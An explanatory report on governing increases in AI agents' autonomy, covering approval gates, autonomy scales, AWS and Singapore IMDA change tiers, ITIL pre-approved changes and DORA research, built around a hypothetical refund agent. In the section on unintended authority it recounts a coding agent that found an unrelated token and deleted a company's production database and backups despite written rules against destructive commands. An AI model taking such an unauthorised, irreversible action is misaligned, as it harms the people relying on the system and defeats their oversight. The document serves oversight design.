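# Change control for raising an AI agent's autonomy inside organizations

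## Agents, approval gates and autonomy levels

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, some of which can change other systems, such as by issuing payments, editing customer records or sending email. Organizations often start by having a person approve each such action, and later let some kinds of action run without prior approval. Change control for that later step defines who may authorize it, what evidence they need, and how staff implement, record and reverse it. Related procedures are much older than agents. IT departments approve some routine changes in advance, and banks have people outside the development team challenge a model before the business relies on it. Governance frameworks written for agents appeared mostly in 2025 and 2026, and they still contain little guidance on removing approval requirements.

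A hypothetical retailer has an AI customer-service agent that proposes 2,000 refunds a week. For each one, the agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and fills in an amount, and a member of staff approves the refund before any money moves. A manager now asks to let refunds under $50 go through without staff approval. Technically, this may be little more than a change to a setting.

### From tool call to action

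There is no generally accepted definition of an agent. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that advises companies on deploying AI, lists common features in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, focuses on a self-directed loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes chatbots and classifiers whose language model does not control the workflow. Tools matter most for governance, because without them an agent's mistakes are confined to the output it shows the user.

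A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it produces a structured request, the tool call, which names a tool and fills in its parameters: refund, this order number, $38, original card. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and runs the matching function, and only then does the payment system move money. Looking up the order was a tool call too, but it changed nothing. OpenAI's guide accordingly separates data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which alter records or send things out. (Agents can also call other agents as tools.)

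An approval gate holds an agent's action between the tool call and its execution until a person accepts, edits or rejects it. According to its documentation, LangChain's software for building agents checks each call against a policy, halts the run if the policy requires review, saves the state, and resumes once the reviewer has decided. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a tool that cancels a customer's order, where the gate is a single line in the tool's definition that sets "needs approval" to "true". OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide describes the pause as applying to the whole run, even when a sub-agent calls the tool that needs approval.

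Instructing an agent to get approval first is much weaker than having the system enforce approval. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA prefers enforcement by the system because a model may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argues that every limit on autonomy must be enforced this way. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and estimates that most organizations deploying agents have no technical enforcement of such limits, though the estimate rests on conversations with practitioners and unnamed surveys. IMDA also recommends blocking the action by default if no approver can be reached.

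### Ability, reach and freedom to act

An agent's abilities, its access permissions, and the actions it may take without a person's approval are separate. The manager's request concerns only the last of these.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. A coding agent that can search and read any file unsupervised, but write to none, has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy. An agent that can browse the web and modify files, but needs a person to approve each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. The same is true of the retailer's agent, which can reach the payment system, but an approval gate holds every payment.

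IMDA offers "capabilities" as a synonym for action-space, which blurs an agent's reach with its ability. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil distinguish the two by rating each system twice. The capability level, C1 to C5, records what the system can technically do, from returning a result when called to running a whole operation. The allowed level, A1 to A5, records what the organization authorizes. Reviewers assess capability first, which sets a ceiling on the allowed level. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable and choose an allowed level at or below that ceiling. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person executes every task by calling the agent, the system goes back for redesign.

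Two deployed systems run below their capability ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a repair from a general goal, which makes it C4, but ExxonMobil runs it at A3, under supervision, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, giving only advice, because nobody can check its conclusions against an external record and engineers cannot remove wrongly sized equipment from the well. Zheng and colleagues regard running below the ceiling as a deliberate choice, and add that a system may run at its ceiling where the organization understands the risks and manages them adequately.

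At the refund desk, ability is whether the model can tell a sound claim from a bad one, and reach is what its credentials let it do in the payment system. Granting the manager's request would change neither; it would only remove the wait for approval. A company that reviews only new models and new access rights could therefore make this change without reviewing it.

### Scales of autonomy

An autonomy level ranks how much an agent may do without a person's approval. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces such rankings to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, but adopts the five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user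 involvement, and treats it as a design decision separable from capability. For example, a strong agent can stop to consult the user before every action, while a simple agent with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised. The five levels are named for the role left to the user.

IMDA refers its readers to that paper and uses four degrees of human involvement. In the first, a person reviews and approves every action. In the second, the person and agent work together; the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can take over at any time. In the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a predefined amount. In the fourth, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. The two scales correspond roughly as follows.

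| Level | User's role | Who does what | Control the level must have | Nearest degree in IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | User plans and directs; agent helps on demand | Invocation or approval before actions | Agent proposes, human operates |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; user can take over | Transfer of control both ways; shared view of progress | Agent and human collaborate |
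| L3 | Consultant | Agent plans and does most of the work; user supplies expertise and preferences | A way to collect detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | None |
| L4 | Approver | Agent involves the user only for failures, missing credentials and consequential actions | Approval for consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | Agent operates, human approves |
| L5 | Observer | Agent does everything; user reads the logs | Emergency off-switch | Agent operates, human observes |

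The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which level 2 is "consultant" and level 3 is "collaborator". This reverses the order above because the titles describe the AI's role, not the user's. A log entry reading "Level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale.

A more serious problem is that these scales disagree about how large a change the retailer is requesting. On IMDA's scale, the agent would move from the first degree to the third. On Reavis's six-level scale, it would move from Level 1, where a person approves each action, to Level 3, where the agent acts freely within boundaries. One of his examples of Level 3 is an agent that approves expenses up to $1,000. On the Feng scale, the agent might well be at L4 both before and after, since an L4 user sets the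 conditions for approval and the manager is only changing a condition. Zheng and colleagues' A3 is broader still, covering actions that a person approves as well as unapproved actions that are reversible or come with some mitigation. Because the same change is two steps on two of the scales and possibly none on the others, they are a poor basis for deciding whether anyone needs to review it.

The scales also describe levels much better than they govern moves between them. Feng and colleagues come closest to a procedure. They propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A new tool or environment invalidates the certificate, and the developer must apply again. To find the level, they suggest running the agent on test tasks with no help, then adding user involvement round by round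 until it reaches a pass mark. They don't specify the pass mark or discuss whether a good record at one level qualifies an agent for the next. Zheng and colleagues let an organization advance a system as it builds confidence and improves its means of rolling back errors, or move it down if conditions change, but they give no figures either. IMDA has one line on the matter, which lists "autonomy adjustments" among the material changes that may require a full governance review. OpenAI's guide recommends human oversight of high-risk actions, such as large refunds, until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. None of these works addresses the statistical question of how many correct refunds would justify that confidence.

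### Where deployed agents run

Products already on sale reach the top of the Feng scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Thirteen were enterprise platforms, on which businesses assemble agents for their own workflows. During design, autonomy is low, around L1 or L2, because a person sets the triggers, actions and guardrails by hand. Once deployed, the agents often operate at L3 to L5. An incoming email or a database change triggers them, and they run without human involvement. The index lists six products with this pattern: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit.

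HubSpot's Breeze, one of the case studies, shows how an agent can lose its approval gate. The creator of a Breeze agent chooses whether its actions need approval, and by default they do. However, agents with automatic triggers can run in background workflows without approval, at L5. A business could therefore raise an agent's autonomy by choosing an automatic trigger, without anyone realizing that this removes an approval.

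The Index draws on public documents and correspondence with developers, and it scores the most capable version of each product that a customer could readily configure, so it is stronger evidence of what the products permit than of how customers use them. Usage data from the same period suggest more cautious use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public interface and estimated that 73% had a person in the loop in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the calls with a limited view of the customers' systems. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the averages may not hold for refund desks.

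The more telling result concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default has the user approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The agent's autonomy thus increases through each user's habits. That may be reasonable for a programmer who is present and sees the result, but at the retailer nobody would be watching as an automatic refund went out.

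### The action class as the unit of change

Reavis leaves open whether a system should have a single autonomy level or different levels for different actions. Two of IMDA's case studies strongly support using different levels. Dayos, a business-automation company, varies the autonomy of the agent that handles its internal IT requests by type of ticket. Before launch, the company scored each type on how bad an error would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer's involvement, and a sample is audited biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes production deployments and security changes.

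Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, also varies its approval rules by type of action. It can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command.

Each change in autonomy applies to an action class, which is a defined kind of action together with its limits, such as "refund under $50 to the original card". Moving a class from human-approved to automatic is a reclassification, and moving it back is a reversal. Deciding class by class suits the evidence, since the retailer can infer a fair amount about $30 refunds from a thousand correct $20 refunds, but almost nothing about cancelling orders. It also keeps a reversal small. Staufer and colleagues found that enterprise platforms sometimes only let customers stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. A retailer in that position would have to shut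 down a working agent to correct one bad refund rule.

When autonomy is granted by narrow class of action, classes that are harmless on their own can combine into something harmful. Anthropic says its call-by-call analysis cannot reconstruct how single actions combine into longer sequences, and Zheng and colleagues insist on rating the capability of the whole system rather than its parts. At the refund desk, for example, a $90 claim could be split into two $45 refunds, each under the limit. The definition of the class has to prevent this, perhaps by allowing only one automatic refund per order, and someone has to review the automatic classes together for harmful combinations.

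Put in these terms, the manager is asking to reclassify "refund under $50 to the original card" and to leave every other refund behind the gate. If all 2,000 weekly refunds fell into the class, just under $100,000 a week could go out unreviewed; the true figure will be lower. Before anyone changes the setting, the retailer has to answer several questions:

- Is this an increase in autonomy, and how large a one?
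- Does the law require a person to decide any of these refunds?
- What evidence would show that the agent's small refunds are sound, and can the staff's past approvals serve as that evidence?
- Who has the authority to agree to the change, and who can block it?
- How do staff put the new status into effect, and where do they record it?
- What would send the class back to human approval, and who may send it there?

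## Recognising and grading an autonomy increase

The manager's request is easy to recognize as an autonomy increase because a named person has asked for a named class of refund to skip staff approval. An agent can also gain autonomy through changes that look like routine configuration, access management or a software update. A company therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on how the change is labeled. One workable test is whether the change lets the agent complete any action that it previously could not perform or that had to wait for a person.

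### Seven routes to more autonomy

Ordinary change processes review code releases, configuration changes and access requests. They will usually catch the removal of an approval gate if the gate sits in code, because a second engineer has to look at the edit. But that engineer may check only that the code works. A one-word edit from "true" to "false" is unlikely to prompt anyone to raise the business question of whether refunds should go out without approval.

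Raising a money or volume limit is easier to miss. Suppose an agent already issues refunds under $50 automatically, and someone raises the limit to $500. The agent's tools and permissions stay the same, and if business staff can edit the limit on a settings page, no engineer sees the change. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in one of IMDA's case studies, prevents this by writing the limit into the authorization. Before each monthly payroll run, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a credential that is valid only for that cycle and caps the total bank transfer. Hardware blocks any action outside those terms.

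A new tool extends the agent's reach, and it also raises autonomy if no gate applies to its actions. For example, a tool for issuing store credit would let the refund agent compensate customers in a way the $50 limit does not cover. The extreme case is a tool that operates a computer and browser, which IMDA describes as allowing any action a person could take with them, so nobody could list the action classes it adds. Under an ordinary process, people will normally notice a new tool because someone has to connect it, but they may miss functions that a vendor adds to an existing tool.

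Widening a credential's permissions has a similar effect (a credential is the key, token or role that software presents to prove its rights). Access reviews catch formal requests made on the agent's behalf, but they can easily miss the change when an administrator helps a colleague by adding a permission to a role the agent also uses.

Under plan approval, a person accepts a sequence of steps and the agent carries them out without stopping. A supervisor might approve "refund everyone affected by Tuesday's late deliveries", and the agent would make forty payments. This does not necessarily weaken review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests, so they may well read a plan more carefully than one of many permission prompts. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different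 approach, so the two rates don't show which kind of review catches more dangerous actions. A change process would miss a switch to plan approval wherever users can choose the approval mode themselves.

It would also miss a user who clicks "always allow". Before running a project's tests, Claude Code shows a prompt that includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", according to Anthropic's documentation. The asterisk stands for whatever follows, so approving one command also approves an undefined group of others. Anthropic makes this permission permanent for shell commands, as Tencent does in CodeBuddy. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost anything. As a partial remedy,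 CodeBuddy can require fresh approval if a later command fits an approved pattern but looks riskier, perhaps because it has a second command attached, according to IMDA.

A vendor can raise an agent's autonomy for many customers at once by changing a default. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans, including the Team plan for businesses, started in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action instead of the user approving it. Administrators could set a different default, but a company whose administrator had not done so could move to auto mode without anyone there requesting it. Anthropic argues that the classifier is safer than users approving actions out of habit, and it may be right, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

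Replacing the underlying model can leave every permission unchanged, so the test above would not count it as an increase. It still belongs on the list because the new model inherits autonomy that the company granted based on the old one's record. A change process will catch a planned upgrade but not a switch that the vendor makes automatically. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Anthropic's safeguards had moved the session to a less capable model before the deletion, and this switch may have contributed to the loss.

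### Amazon's three tiers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes the more detailed of two schemes for grading such changes. Its *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends matching the level of review to the risk, because heavy approval slows routine work and people bypass it in emergencies, while having no approval lets through changes that cause incidents.

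| Tier | Changes covered | Validation | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Minor prompt wording, logging configuration and similar edits that cannot materially alter the agent's behavior | Automated | None |
| 2, medium risk | New tool integrations, changes to prompt structure, adjustments to model parameters | Automated | Peer review |
| 3, high risk | Autonomy level increases, new tool categories, model changes, guardrail modifications | Automated | Several stakeholders, including the technical lead and the business owner |

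A change must pass automated validation before it reaches a human approver. This validation consists of minimum evaluation scores, regression tests of behavior, security scans and performance benchmarks. After release, the system should revert a change automatically if quality falls below a set threshold, and AWS advises testing this rollback every quarter. AWS leaves the thresholds and the exact criteria for each tier to the customer.

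Automated validation is much less useful for removing an approval gate than for the other Tier 3 changes. Regression tests compare the agent's behavior before and after a change. When the retailer removes the gate, the agent proposes the same refunds as before, so it will pass. The tests do not measure the effect of losing the person who might have stopped a bad refund. The decision to remove the gate therefore depends almost entirely on the people who approve the change and the evidence they are given.

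### Singapore's triggers and grades

IMDA added a passage on change management in version 1.5 of its framework (May 2026), after feedback from more than 60 companies. Its reasoning is that small modifications to a complex system of agents can cascade into large effects. It recommends that organizations define what sets off a review, and suggests four kinds of trigger:

- technical, such as a model update or a modified tool
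- environmental, such as a shift in the agent's domain or the business context
- performance, such as anomalous behavior or declining results
- regulatory, meaning a change in compliance requirements

Organizations then grade the change. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may get a lighter review. Material changes, such as model updates and autonomy adjustments, may require a full governance review. Critical changes, which affect high-stakes decisions, may require an immediate risk reassessment.

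The main advantage of IMDA's approach over the AWS scheme is its triggers. The AWS scheme applies only when someone proposes a change, but under IMDA's approach a new consumer law or a holiday rush of unfamiliar claims could start a review of the refund agent even if nobody had changed it. However, IMDA's passage does not specify any validation or approvers, and the word "may" in all three grades leaves a company free to do very little.

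AWS and IMDA also rank changes in autonomy differently. AWS puts every increase in its highest tier, while IMDA puts adjustments in the middle tier and reserves the highest for high stakes. Only IMDA's ranking separates a $50 refund from a loan decision. But IMDA's "adjustments" include reductions, whereas AWS specifies "increases", so a company that followed IMDA's wording literally might hold a full governance review before reducing a malfunctioning agent's autonomy.

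Applied to the seven routes, both schemes have gaps.

| Route | AWS | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an approval gate | Tier 3 | Material |
| Raising a money or volume limit | Not named; Tier 3 if staff treat the limit as a guardrail | Not named; material if staff treat it as an autonomy adjustment |
| Adding a tool | Tier 2, or Tier 3 for a new category of tool | A trigger for review, with no grade |
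| Widening a credential | Not named | Not named |
| Approving plans instead of steps | Not named; Tier 3 if staff recognize an autonomy increase | Not named; material if staff recognize an autonomy adjustment |
| A user choosing "always allow" | Not named | Not named |
| Replacing the model | Tier 3 | Material |

Prompt edits are also a weak point, because both schemes place minor ones in the lowest grade. If the refund limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions, raising it from $50 to $500 takes only a small change of wording. AWS excludes edits that could materially alter behavior from Tier 1, but the person making the edit will often decide whether it could. The retailer would do better to grade each change by its effect on what the agent can complete alone, whichever component it touches.

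### Authority that nobody decided to grant

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. The company's founder described the sequence the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. The whole sequence took nine seconds and also deleted the volume's backups.

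*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. It is clearer that written rules against destructive commands did not stop the request. Crane says both Cursor and the project's own configuration included such rules.

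*AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. Crane restored service from a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, according to its reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

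Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. Crane says that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each one effectively gave full access. Abdelwahab contradicts this, listing narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work needed. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the narrower tokens limit how much of an account the holder can reach, and Abdelwahab does not describe any of them as restricted to one kind of operation, such as managing domains.

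On either account, nobody at PocketOS decided that a coding agent could delete production data. The company created a token for domains and stored it in a file the agent could read. Each step was unremarkable, and it isn't clear that either grading scheme would have caught any of them, because none was a change to the agent. A company that grades only proposed changes may start from a mistaken belief about the authority the agent already has.

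Amazon had a milder case in December 2025, when an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region. The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, blamed the company's coding agent, Kiro. Amazon attributed it to a misconfigured role and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorization by default before acting. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but in either case someone has to find the excess permission before an agent uses it.

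The retailer can do that by listing every credential the agent can read, including those left in files, and then having the agent attempt forbidden actions, a test IMDA recommends for OpenClaw. If the payment system would honor a $5,000 refund request from the agent, the $50 limit depends entirely on the software in front of that system. Railway's fix was to delay every deletion made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. This leaves agents with the same authority but gives people time to undo a mistake.

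### The change request

A written request collects these points before anyone approves the change. In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, AWS says that a reviewer should see a description, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the execution history before approving a single action. A request to reclassify a whole class of actions needs most of the same material. Instead of the agent's reasoning, however, it needs limits, an owner and a way to reverse the change, because the reasoning about one refund is of little use when thousands will follow.

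The reversibility entry is difficult for the manager because a $40 refund is a small loss, but one the retailer cannot easily recover. AWS reserves automatic operation for actions that are both low-risk and reversible, and requires explicit approval for irreversible ones. The approvers could accept hard-to-reverse refunds because the sums are small, or ask for a delay before payment, like the one Railway introduced for deletions.

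Multiplying the usual volume by $50 can also underestimate the worst case. A software fault, or customers who discover that small claims always succeed, could push the number of refunds well above 2,000 a week. A weekly cap limits the total amount refunded, provided that the payment system enforces it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change requested | Move from human-approved to automatic |
| Action class | "Refund under $50 to the original card" |
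| Limits | One automatic refund per order; no more than 2,000 automatic refunds a week; all other refunds still wait for staff approval |
| Access | The payment system rejects any refund outside these limits that lacks staff approval; the agent can read no other payment credential |
| Configuration covered | The current model, instructions and tools |
| Grade | Tier 3 (AWS); material (IMDA) |
| Reversibility | Low: after payment, the retailer depends on the customer to return the money |
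| Worst case | 2,000 wrong refunds in one week, costing just under $100,000 |
| Owner | The refund desk manager, who answers for losses in this class |
| Evidence offered | Staff accepted the agent's last 1,000 proposals in this class without a rejection or edit; nobody has measured how many wrong proposals staff would catch |
| Reversal plan | Switch the approval gate back on; keep enough trained staff to review 2,000 refunds a week; rehearse the switch before launch and every quarter |

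## Pre-approved changes in IT change management

The manager wants the retailer to approve a class of refunds once, instead of approving 2,000 refunds a week one at a time. IT departments have long done much the same for routine technical work. Many of them follow ITIL, a body of guidance on running IT services that the British government started in the 1980s and the certification company PeopleCert now owns. ITIL's official practice guide, as quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could directly or indirectly affect a service. That definition is broad enough to include switching off the refund agent's approval gate.

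### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL sorts changes by how people authorize them. Standard changes are low-risk and routine, and staff make them by following a documented, pre-authorized procedure. Under Metro State's *Change Enablement*, an ITIL-style university policy, standard changes need no new assessment each time, and IT staff often handle them as service requests, like an order for a laptop. Normal changes need scheduling, assessment and authorization, with more assessment for riskier changes. Emergency changes must go in as soon as possible, for example to end a major outage, so authorization is faster and may rest on less assessment. The unofficial guide ITIL v5 Compass lists the same types for version 5. For the retailer, turning the approval gate back on during a wave of fraudulent claims would be an emergency change.

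A change advisory board assesses proposed changes and advises on whether to authorize them. Its members usually come from IT operations, security and the business departments that a change could affect. They meet on a fixed schedule, often weekly, to review the larger upcoming changes. Much of their work is spotting clashes, such as network maintenance planned for the same night as a payment system upgrade.

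Formally, the board only advises. The decision is made by a change authority, the person or group the organization designates for that kind of change. Metro State says ITIL 4 encourages organizations to let peer reviewers or automated tests authorize changes where they can, to avoid delays. In many companies, however, the board in effect approves or blocks changes, and most of the criticism is about these boards.

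### How a normal change becomes a standard one

Organizations differ in how they move a repeated change from normal to standard, but there is a usual route. For example, suppose the retailer's IT department often replaces card terminals in its shops.

1. Staff replace terminals several times as normal changes, and someone assesses and authorizes each one. The change log shows whether each replacement worked or had to be undone. The organization decides how many successes are enough.
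2. An engineer writes down the procedure, including how to test the new terminal and how to put the old one back.
3. The department turns the procedure into a request template with most fields already filled in. Staff can enter only the shop, the date and the serial number. Anything that doesn't fit the template goes through as a normal change.
4. The change authority assesses the risk of the procedure itself, as thoroughly as for any normal change, and authorizes it. This one decision covers all later replacements.
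5. Staff carry out replacements without asking again, but they still log each one.
6. At set intervals, perhaps yearly, someone reviews the log and checks that the procedure still matches the equipment. A new model of terminal calls for a new assessment.
7. If a replacement goes badly wrong, the department withdraws the standard status. Replacements go back to being normal changes until someone has found the cause and corrected the procedure.

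Pre-approved changes are the closest match to reclassification among established practices. In both, an organization approves a type of action instead of each instance, and it can withdraw that approval. The approval also applies to the task, not to whoever performs it. An engineer who may replace terminals without asking still can't alter the network freely, just as the refund agent would not be allowed to cancel orders.

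| Standard change | Counterpart for refunds under $50 |
|---|---|
| Successful runs as a normal change | Staff accepted the agent's last 1,000 proposals in the class |
| Written procedure | Definition of the action class and its limits |
| Template that excludes anything else | Payment system that rejects refunds outside the limits |
| One authorization of the procedure | Approval of the change request |
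| Periodic review of the log | Periodic review of automatic refunds |
| Withdrawal of standard status | Reversal to human approval |

### Where the comparison breaks down

An engineer making a pre-approved change repeats a fixed procedure, while an agent issuing refunds makes a new decision each time. For example, two $38 refunds to the original card produce nearly identical log entries, even though the agent may have approved one because of a photograph of a broken lamp and the other because of a claim that contradicts the courier's delivery record.

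A track record is therefore weaker evidence for refund decisions than for terminal replacements. Twenty successful replacements all test the same procedure, whereas a thousand accepted refunds each test a separate judgment and are a poor guide to a kind of claim that hasn't come up yet. The change can also alter the mix of claims once customers discover that no person reviews the small ones, a problem that doesn't arise when replacing terminals.

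Wrong refunds are also much harder to notice than failed standard changes. A shop whose new terminal cannot take payments will phone the IT department within minutes, but a customer who receives a refund that the retailer didn't owe has no reason to complain. Withdrawing pre-approval after a failure works for standard changes largely because people report failures quickly. A retailer that relied on complaints might not learn of wrong refunds for a very long time, so it has to check a sample of refunds after payment.

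The retailer can narrow the gap by fixing everything except the judgment. The limits already settle the maximum amount, the destination and the number of automatic refunds per order, so the agent decides only whether the customer is owed the money and how much. A tighter class would shrink that decision further. If it covered only parcels that the courier's own system marks as lost, with the order price as the refund, the agent would have almost nothing to decide, and the class would come close to a true standard change. (At that point the retailer might reasonably ask whether it needs an agent for those refunds at all.)

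### What the DORA surveys found about approval

ITIL does not specify how much outside approval the remaining changes need. The best-known evidence on this comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program that became part of Google Cloud in 2018. In DevOps, the people who build software work closely with those who run it, and they release small changes often.

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* first reported that teams delivered more slowly when a board or other outside body had to approve releases, with a negligible effect on failed changes. Teams that relied on peer review performed better. The report analyzed more than 9,200 responses from technical professionals in 110 countries. *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim's book on the research, linked external approval to longer lead times, fewer releases and slower recovery. It found no correlation with the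 share of changes that failed, and called external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

According to a passage that mattorb quotes in notes on the book, requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with delivery performance. This result bears more directly on agents than the book's better-known one, because a company that removes approval gates class by class ends up with roughly that arrangement.

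DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) re-examined change approval in a survey of almost 1,000 people. The researchers sorted teams into low, medium, high and elite performers by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach production, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of their changes failed. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from a board or senior manager. The researchers found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures. They did find support for the idea that it can backfire, because more approvals slow the process, so teams release larger batches less often, and a large batch does more damage when it fails. Whatever the approval process, respondents who knew the steps for getting a change accepted were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

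These surveys cannot establish that boards cause poor performance. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, surveyed them at a single point in time, and fitted a correlation-based model to their descriptions of their own teams. The 2019 report also observes that organizations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, which alone would make boards more common at struggling companies. Company size is another possible explanation for the link. Organizations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and the researchers suspected that the causes were heavy process and tightly coupled systems, in which one team's change can easily break another's work. Such systems could lead a company to set up a board and also cause its poor results.

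The 2.6 figure is also weaker evidence about risk than it seems. Two of the four measures are about speed, and a board almost inevitably adds waiting time. The failure rate matters more to a company worried about losses, and there the research found no evidence of a benefit, which doesn't establish that there is none. The publications also don't fully agree. The 2014 report found no effect on recovery times, while *Accelerate* found slower recovery. At one point the 2019 report summarizes the earlier research as a negative correlation between heavy approval and failure rates, which, taken literally, would favor boards.

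The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, as quoted by sysdesign-wiki, provides some support from outside DORA. It found that financial firms that made small, frequent releases had a higher share of successful changes than firms that waited longer between releases. This finding is about batch size, so it bears only indirectly on approval. Overall, the case that boards slow delivery is fairly strong, and much stronger than the case that they do nothing for safety.

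### Boards and peer review

The first argument for a board is that it coordinates changes across teams. A team may test its own change perfectly without knowing that another team plans to take down a shared database the same evening. A board's minutes and change records also provide an audit trail of who authorized what. Finally, boards enforce separation of duties, the rule that someone other than the author must approve a change, so that no one person controls a process from end to end. DORA cites the payment card industry's security standard as one framework that requires this separation.

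DORA's *Streamlining change approval* argues that peer review and automated checks can meet most of these needs more efficiently. A second person on the same team can review the change, and the development platform records the review and approval. Automated tests find many faults within minutes of an edit, whereas a board might not meet until the following week. Board members may also be too far from the work to understand what a change will do. The 2019 report suggests automatically blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. The retailer's weekly cap on automatic refunds works the same way.

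One problem with boards may be that they exclude the people who do the work. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), a separate industry survey, found that firms with high employee involvement in change management were more than five times as likely to have highly effective change management as firms with low involvement. The firms with the heaviest manual processes involved their employees least. This is another correlation, but it suggests that a board could improve by including the staff who review refunds every day.

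DORA's guidance keeps boards for coordination, process improvement, and business decisions that involve a trade-off and need approval at a higher level. Reclassification belongs in that last group because it trades staff time against possible losses. It also happens rarely, and if the retailer had to wait two weeks for a meeting, it would pay for two more weeks of the review it already does. An engineer's colleague can confirm that the new setting works, but has no authority to accept almost $100,000 a week in unreviewed refunds on the company's behalf. DORA's findings are a good reason not to send every refund or minor prompt edit to a board, but they give little reason to exempt the removal of an approval gate.

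### When AI writes the changes

AI coding tools have put more pressure on manual review. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Greater AI adoption was associated with faster delivery, reversing the previous year's result, although Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gains were "not a huge improvement". Adoption was still associated with more instability, meaning more failed releases and unplanned repair work. Thirty percent of respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code. In the foreword, Gene Kim concludes that when AI speeds up development, the systems that control it must speed up too.

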